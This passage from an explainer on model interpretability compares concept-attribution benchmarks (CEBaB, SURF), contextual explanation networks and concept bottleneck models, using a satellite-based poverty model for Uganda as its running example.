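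To check the code, Marx and colleagues divide the adversary's average squared error by the attribute's variance. A ratio of 1 means the adversary does no better than always guessing the average. If the ratio is below 1, the code still contains information about the attribute, and the audit may have missed some of the attribute's influence. They also warn that the attributions don't add up to the prediction, because each attribute has its own encoder and decoder.

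### Comparing estimates with real edits

All of these methods return a number, whether or not it is correct. To test such numbers, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts.

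Five people checked each aspect in every text, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as requested. Abraham and colleagues then trained models to predict the rating. The real effect of a change is the difference between a model's outputs for the two versions of a review, which is the causal concept effect for a single case. Abraham and colleagues scored each explanation method by the average distance between its estimates and these real effects.

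The table gives the errors for BERT, where lower is better. Direction error ignores the size of an effect, and size error ignores its direction.

| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Output for another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
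| Regression of outputs on aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The second row is a crude baseline that looks for an unrelated review with the right combination of aspects and treats it as the edited version. It came first on size and tied for first on direction with INLP, a method that removes a concept from the activations. The regression, essentially the method the ministry's analyst used, had the lowest combined error. TCAV was no better than random on direction.

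TCAV's poor result may come partly from the test itself. The baseline and the regression receive the old and new values of the aspect, while TCAV receives only its name, so it can't distinguish making the food better from making it worse. An estimate that points the same way for both changes is right for only one of them, so its average direction error is 1 if the two are equally common. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the methods receive different information.

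The regression's good result is only mildly reassuring for the ministry, because the aspects were in effect derived attributes, unlike the survey answers. They are topics in the reviews, and Abraham and colleagues used another model to predict their values from the text.

CEBaB also shows that a yes/no label can combine cases with different effects. Each aspect has three values: positive, negative and not mentioned. Changing the food aspect from positive to negative lowered BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, but changing it from positive to not mentioned lowered the rating by only 0.82. If the label recorded only whether a review praises the food, "no" would cover both negative and not mentioned, and the measured effect would depend on how many reviews of each kind were in the sample.

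A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (2026), tests explanations of large language models with structural counterfactuals, which are altered cases derived from an explicit model of how the attributes cause one another. It repeats the finding that popular methods often do no better on CEBaB than simple matching, and it cites calls for benchmarks that cover both direct and indirect effects. Because CEBaB's editors held the other aspects fixed, their edits can't show what happens when one attribute changes another, such as when a new power line makes a village brighter.

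A surrogate can also fail in ways that the usual measures hide. Kumar and Ahuja tested these measures in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). They took a network's own output layer as a perfect explanation, then randomised the importance of each concept, and finally randomised the concepts too. A good measure should give a worse score at each step. One existing measure gave the same score when the importances were random. A version of another scored a completely random explanation as matching 97.6% of the network's predictions, and the perfect one as matching 9%.

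Their own measure, SURF, adds up the concepts, weighted by their stated importances, and compares the result with the network's output for every class. One of its two scores, the probability error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. In the second step, with random importances, the surrogate still predicted the same class as the network 97.5% of the time, but its probability error was 0.86.

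Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels, using five concepts per class, and judged none of them faithful. The best was a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations with a few active features at a time. Its probability error was 0.195 on photographs of objects. Another method matched the predicted class 99.7% of the time but had an error of 0.384.

They didn't test ELUDE or TCAV, so these results don't show that methods with labelled attributes are unfaithful. But ELUDE measures the share of the model it explains only by how often the explanation predicts the same class as the model. In the radio example, fitting the two steps to the scores by least squares gives an urban household without a radio a score of 0.49, while the model gives it 0.2. Both scores are below 0.5, so ELUDE would count them as a match.

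### Choosing the labels

How much of a model the labels explain depends on which labels someone collected. For the night-light model, replacing radio ownership with "urban" would raise the share explained from 80% to 100%, while replacing it with a label unrelated to where people live would lower the share to 50%, since always guessing "poor" is right half the time.

ELUDE's results for scenes depend on the labels in the same way. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only objects and parts that appeared in at least 150 of their training photographs. For indoor sports and leisure, only the label "sky" received any weight, and its presence counts against an indoor scene. When they looked at the photographs with extreme values on the unnamed features, some of these features seemed to stand for bowling alleys or castle-like buildings. Adding these as labels would raise the share explained without changing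 the network.

They warn that others could misuse a small remainder to claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable. The number of unnamed features is a poor measure of their importance. For the bird network that predicts attributes first, only eight unnamed features raised the share from 29.4% to over 80%.

ELUDE measures what the labels miss, but TCAV does not, so a high TCAV score for stripes doesn't show whether the network also relies on the grass. Kumar and Ahuja add that labels are expensive and subjective, and that a fixed list of attributes can bias the explanation. Methods that discover concepts don't need such a list, but someone still has to look at the results and name them.

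None of the ministry's 65 survey variables describes the photograph, so a model that responded to the brown tint of the dry season would appear to respond to the survey answers most common in places photographed in that season. The analyst could test for this by adding the month of each satellite photograph as a variable.

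## Models that predict through separate attributes

Since f never receives the survey answers, the ministry could train a new model that does. One option is Al-Shedivat and colleagues' contextual explanation network. It uses its weights on the survey answers to calculate the prediction, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

### How the network predicts

The first part, the *encoder*, is a neural network that takes the raw input x and outputs a constant b and one weight for each attribute. The second part applies these to the attributes. For a yes/no outcome, it is a logistic regression:

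(b, w₁, …, wₖ) = φ(x)

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ

Here φ is the encoder and p is the predicted probability of "poor". The left side of the second line is the *log-odds*, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and rises with p. The attributes in these equations need not be binary or derived from x.

The general definition allows the encoder to be uncertain about the weights:

P(y | a, x) = ∫ P(y | a, θ) · P(θ | x) dθ

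where y is the outcome and θ stands for the constant and the weights together. In the experiments, the encoder outputs a single θ for each x, which reduces the integral to the logistic regression above.

An unrestricted encoder can produce unstable weights that overfit. It also gives every case its own weights, so a user gets no overview of the patterns in the data. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore make the encoder mix its weights from a *dictionary* of K fixed entries:

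θ = α₁(x)θ₁ + α₂(x)θ₂ + … + α_K(x)θ_K

The shares α₁ to α_K depend on x, are never negative and add up to 1. The entries θ₁ to θ_K are the same for every case, and a lasso penalty pushes many of their weights to zero.

In an invented example with two entries, the encoder outputs shares of 0.75 and 0.25 for a photograph of the edge of a town:

| | Constant | Electricity | Unreliable water |
|---|---|---|---|
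| Entry 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Entry 2 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Weights for this photograph | 1.25 | −1.125 | 1.25 |

A household with electricity and unreliable water has log-odds of 1.25 − 1.125 + 1.25 = 1.375, which is a probability of 0.80. If the electricity answer changes to no and the photograph stays the same, the log-odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. The analyst could not do this calculation with the original model.

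Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, so that the network gives the recorded outcomes a high probability:

minimise −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | aᵢ, φ(xᵢ)) + penalties

The network is an ordinary logistic regression when its dictionary has one entry. In the experiments, its validation error with many entries was close to that of a deep network.

A dictionary can itself be informative. For film reviews, the attributes were graded values for 50 topics, and the dictionary had 16 entries. One entry gives a weight of 0.3 to a topic whose top words include "disney" and "family", and −0.2 to a topic about sex and violence. Another gives the same topics weights of −0.2 and 0.2. The encoder can therefore count violence against a children's film and in favor of another kind of film.

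### Older models with changing weights

Statisticians have used linear models with changing coefficients since 1993, when Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced *varying-coefficient models*:

y = β₁(x)a₁ + … + βₖ(x)aₖ + error

Each coefficient is a smooth function of another variable, such as time. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review of such methods, give the classical way to estimate the coefficients for a new case x*:

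θ(x*) = the θ that maximises Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x*) · log P(yᵢ | aᵢ, θ)

K measures how similar two cases are. Like LIME, this method fits a simple model with more weight on nearby samples, but it fits recorded outcomes instead of a model's outputs. It also defines "nearby" by x, whereas the analyst's regression had to use the survey answers.

A varying-coefficient model works well when x is a date or an age. For photographs, someone would have to decide what makes two of them similar, whereas a contextual explanation network learns this during training. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) writes both kinds of model as θ = zQ, where z is a code computed from x and Q is a matrix. In a varying-coefficient model, Q leaves z unchanged. In a contextual explanation network, z contains the shares and Q is the dictionary.

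A *mixture of experts*, a design from 1991, also has a dictionary and shares, but mixes predictions instead of weights:

P(y | a, x) = α₁(x) · P(y | a, θ₁) + … + α_K(x) · P(y | a, θ_K)

For the household with electricity and unreliable water, entry 1 gives a probability of 0.88 and entry 2 gives 0.38. The mixture predicts 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.75, while the contextual explanation network predicted 0.80. The predictions are close, but the network can show the user one set of weights for the household, while the mixture has two. Classical mixtures of experts also give the same variables to the gating function and the experts, and let each expert be as complex as the designer likes.

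*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes two problems with letting every weight vary in models that adapt to different environments. The model has to estimate how each weight varies, even for attributes whose effect is the same everywhere, and it has to extrapolate beyond the range of its training data. A dictionary helps with the second problem because the shares add up to 1, so an unusual photograph can't produce a weight more extreme than the largest or smallest one in the dictionary. It can still produce the wrong mixture.

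### The Uganda study

Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained the network on 500 of the Ugandan household clusters and tested it on the other 142. An image network that other researchers had trained to predict night light turned the satellite images into 4,096 numbers. The encoder used these numbers to mix 16 dictionary entries, each with weights for the 65 survey variables.

| Model | Information used | Accuracy | AUC |
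|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5% | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7% | 82.2 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | Both | 77.4% | 78.7 |
| Mixture of experts | Both | 77.9% | 85.4 |
| Contextual explanation network | Both | 81.5% | 84.2 |

The AUC, given here as a percentage, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen poor cluster higher than a randomly chosen non-poor one. The mixture of experts had the highest AUC.

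With 142 test clusters, the standard error of the network's 81.5% accuracy is about 3.3 percentage points. The network's lead over the mixture of experts is 3.6 points, or about five clusters, so it could easily be chance. Its lead over the survey alone is 5.8 points, or about eight clusters. Because the models were compared on the same clusters, these differences are more reliable than they would seem from two separate standard errors. How much more depends on how often the models disagreed, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues don't report.

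The size of the test is also unclear. An accuracy of 81.5% on 142 clusters would mean 115.7 correct, which isn't a whole number, so the figure is probably an average over several runs. The appendix mentions five-fold cross-validation, in which each cluster is tested once. If all 642 clusters were tested this way, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. The gain over the survey alone would then be fairly convincing, but the gain over the mixture of experts still wouldn't be.

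The encoder could mix 16 entries but usually selected one of two, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues call M1 and M2. It tended to select M1 for urban clusters and M2 for rural ones. The two entries differ considerably in how they weight the reliability of the water source and the proportion of houses with walls of unburnt brick. On a map, M1 appears mostly around the major cities, where night light is also brightest.

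The match with night light is less impressive because the image features came from a network trained to predict night light. The urban and rural pattern also suggests a simpler model. The survey already records whether each cluster is urban or rural, so an analyst could fit one logistic regression for urban clusters and another for rural ones, without the photographs. The study doesn't include this comparison, so we can't tell whether the images contributed anything beyond what the urban or rural label would have.

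### When the encoder decides alone

Suppose the photographs were good enough to show which households are poor. The encoder could then output a constant of 5 for those households and −5 for the others, together with small, arbitrary weights. The predictions would be right whatever the survey answers were. A user would still see weights for water and electricity, but those weights would not affect the predictions.

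Al-Shedivat and colleagues identify two situations that encourage this failure. In the first, x predicts the outcome well and already contains the information in the attributes a, as it does when a is derived from x. In the second, the attributes predict the outcome poorly. Separately recorded attributes are safer in one respect, because they can contribute information that the encoder doesn't have.

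Their remedy is to reward weights that leave the outcome open. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | θ) measures how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who knows the weights but not the attributes. Training estimates it on a small batch of cases by applying the weights for case i to the attributes of every case j in the batch:

qᵢ(y) = average over j of P(y | aⱼ, φ(xᵢ))

H(Y | θ) ≈ −average over i of Σ_y P(y | aᵢ, φ(xᵢ)) · log₂ qᵢ(y)

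A constant of 5 with weights of zero gives every household a probability of 0.993, so the entropy is only 0.06 bits. Weights that classify half the batch as poor and half as not poor give 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Training minimises the prediction error while increasing this entropy.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues illustrate the penalty with artificial points in three dimensions, where the vertical position was x and the other two coordinates were the attributes. The two classes could be told apart by x alone. Without the penalty, the network used one dictionary entry for each class, whereas with it, each entry separated the two classes within its own part of the space. The example shows that the penalty can work, but it was built to show this. The description of the Uganda models mentions only the dictionary and the lasso penalty.

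They also prove a lower limit on what the attributes contribute. If the network's expected accuracy is at least 1 − ε and the conditional entropy is at least δ bits, then

accuracy with the attributes − accuracy from the weights alone ≥ (δ − 1) / log₂ C − ε

where C is the number of classes. For ten digits, an entropy of 3 bits and an error of 2%, the attributes contribute at least 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, or 58 percentage points. For two classes, δ can't exceed 1, so the right side is never positive. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a decision between poor and not poor.

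For Uganda, Al-Shedivat and colleagues report conditional entropies of about 77% for M1 and 72% for M2, and say that these values, along with the high accuracy, make them confident in the explanations. If the percentages are shares of one bit, the two outcomes split about 77 to 23 for M1 and 80 to 20 for M2. Someone who knew only which entry the encoder had selected could then be right 77% to 80% of the time by guessing that entry's more common outcome. The survey answers would have added only a few points to reach the accuracy of 81.5%.

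That is hard to reconcile with the 62.5% accuracy of the image features, because the encoder's selection depends on the same features. The reported entropies may come from the batch formula, which also applies M1 to households that the encoder would have given M2. In that case, they show that different survey answers would change the prediction, but not how well the encoder alone predicts poverty. The gap between 62.5% and 81.5% is better evidence that the survey answers mattered. Shuffling the answers among test households and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct check.

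High accuracy is weaker evidence when the attributes are derived from the input. On handwritten digits, the network had an error rate of 0.76%, almost the same as that of a convolutional network that used only the image. The encoder could therefore have determined the predictions on its own, although the experiment with noisy attributes suggests that it didn't.

### Reading off the weights with LIME

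Al-Shedivat and colleagues' proof that LIME recovers the weights of a trained contextual explanation network covers two classes and relies on these conditions:

- The encoder outputs one θ for each x, and the explanation is a logistic regression.
- The encoder is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the change in x.
- LIME draws pairs of inputs and attributes from a distribution concentrated around the case, varying the two independently.
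- LIME fits the log-odds instead of the probability, and the proof leaves out the penalty on long explanations.

The conclusion is that the probability of an error larger than t goes to zero as t grows. This is weak, because it is true of almost any estimate. The idea behind the proof is more useful. At each sample x′, the log-odds are a linear function of the attributes with weights φ(x′). If the samples are close to x, their weights are close to φ(x), so they all lie near the same linear function. With one attribute and no constant term, LIME's weight is an average of the weights at the samples, so its error is at most L · r if no sampled input is farther than r from x.

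The easiest choice is r = 0, which keeps the photograph fixed and changes only the answers. The log-odds are then exactly linear in the answers, and LIME recovers the weights without error once it has enough different samples. LIME is therefore a good check on the network's implementation, but it is redundant as an explanation because the network already outputs its weights.

### Other simple models

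The second part of the network doesn't have to be a logistic regression. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also used a chain of linear models, with separate weights for each week, to predict how long patients in intensive care would survive. In one dataset, these weights revealed a variable that recorded whether the patient had died in hospital, which the researchers removed. Their published chart still includes whether a patient was in a coma or intubated at month two, and a reader has to notice that a doctor couldn't know this at admission.

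Lengerich, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Machine Learning*, generalise the approach by keeping the encoder but allowing other models in the second part. Ellington, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized*, describe a software package that implements this. It works with any encoder and any simple model, as long as both are differentiable, because training uses gradients. They write that contextual explanation networks handle only linear models. This is a little unfair given the survival chains, although those were also linear in the attributes.

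The simple model can also describe relations among variables instead of predicting an outcome. In *Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors*, Ellington, Lengerich and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate gene regulation network for each tumour. Yao and colleagues point out that estimating a set of parameters from a single observation requires further assumptions. An encoder supplies one by using the same rule to turn every tumour's context into a network. The result for one tumour therefore depends heavily on what the encoder learned from the others.

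### Predicting the attributes first

*Concept bottleneck models*, introduced in 2020, also predict through named attributes, but they compute the attributes from the raw input:

â = T(x), then y = ψ(â)

T is a neural network that predicts the attributes, and ψ is often linear. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the two training losses. One compares the predicted attributes with labels that people supplied, and the other compares the final prediction with the true outcome.

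Such a model needs the labels for training but not for use, which is a big practical advantage over a contextual explanation network. But its attributes are again derived from the input, so two households in the same photograph get the same value for "unreliable water supply", even if one has a well.

The invented country with the radios shows what can go wrong. Suppose a bottleneck model has to predict a score of 0.2 for urban households and 0.8 for rural ones, with radio ownership as its only attribute. From the night light, T correctly estimates an 80% chance of a radio for urban households and 20% for rural ones. The rule

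score = 1 − â

then gives exactly 0.2 and 0.8. The model appears to predict perfectly from radio ownership, with a weight of −1, but the value called "radio" is only a measure of brightness. If an interviewer corrects it for an urban household without a radio, changing 0.8 to 0, the score jumps from 0.2 to 1. Replacing the estimate with the truth makes the prediction much worse.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, have built concepts into a large language model, Steerling-8B. They first collected over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and trained an annotator to label passages of text with them. A module just before the output layer then represents the model's internal state as a sum of directions, most simply

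h = c₁e₁ + … + cₙeₙ + remainder

where cᵢ is the strength of concept i and eᵢ is its direction. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of what the concepts and the remainder contribute. The remainder includes a part trained without labels, which absorbs information that the named concepts miss. ELUDE also divides a model into a labelled and an unlabelled part, but it does so after training.

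Masking a word to measure its effect also causes less of the trouble in Steerling-8B that black patches caused for image classifiers. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked words in a text, so masked words are a normal part of its input.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module makes up 4% of the parameters, and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller training runs, the performance lost by adding the module didn't grow with scale, and the model predicted concepts more accurately as computation increased. These are the developer's own figures, but they are evidence against the common belief that an interpretable model must be much weaker.

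The sum is exact, but a direction labelled "medicine" might also encode a formal style, just as the radio value encoded brightness. Steerling-8B's concepts are graded rather than on/off, but its annotator computes them from the text, so they could not include a fact about the writer that the text doesn't contain.

### What the ministry would have to give up

A contextual explanation network can use the survey answers as recorded, but it needs them for every prediction. A poverty model based on satellite photographs is useful mainly because it covers places that no interviewer has visited, and it loses that advantage if the ministry has to survey each household first. In the Uganda study, logistic regression on the survey alone was already right in 75.7% of cases.

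Incomplete surveys are less of a problem. Yao and colleagues describe models that treat the pattern of missing measurements as part of the context, so the encoder receives a list of the unanswered questions and can give more weight to the answered ones. If every answer were missing, only the constant would remain, and the network would be another model that predicts from the photograph without an explanation.

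The encoder also remains a black box, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues list as a limitation. An official can see how much the water supply counted for a household, but not why the photograph led to those weights. To find out, she could run LIME on the encoder's shares with super-pixels as attributes, but she would then have to deal with segmentation and replacement colours again.

The new network also doesn't explain the existing model. If the existing model has already decided who gets aid, an applicant wants to know the reasons for that decision, and the weights of a network trained later on recorded poverty don't show them.

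The ministry might try to train the network on the old model's scores instead of recorded poverty, and use it as a surrogate for that model. This can work when the decision-maker had both kinds of information. Deuschel and colleagues do something similar with medical decisions, where the doctor normally knows both the patient's history and the current observations. Their encoder takes the history and sets the weights for the observations.

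The ministry's model used only the photograph, so its score is a function of x alone. The encoder can reproduce that score perfectly by setting the constant equal to it and every survey weight to zero. The entropy penalty would push the weights away from zero, but then two households in the same photograph with different survey answers would get different predictions, while the ministry's model gives them the same score. Zero survey weights, which count as a failure when the network predicts poverty, are correct here because the ministry's model ignores the survey.
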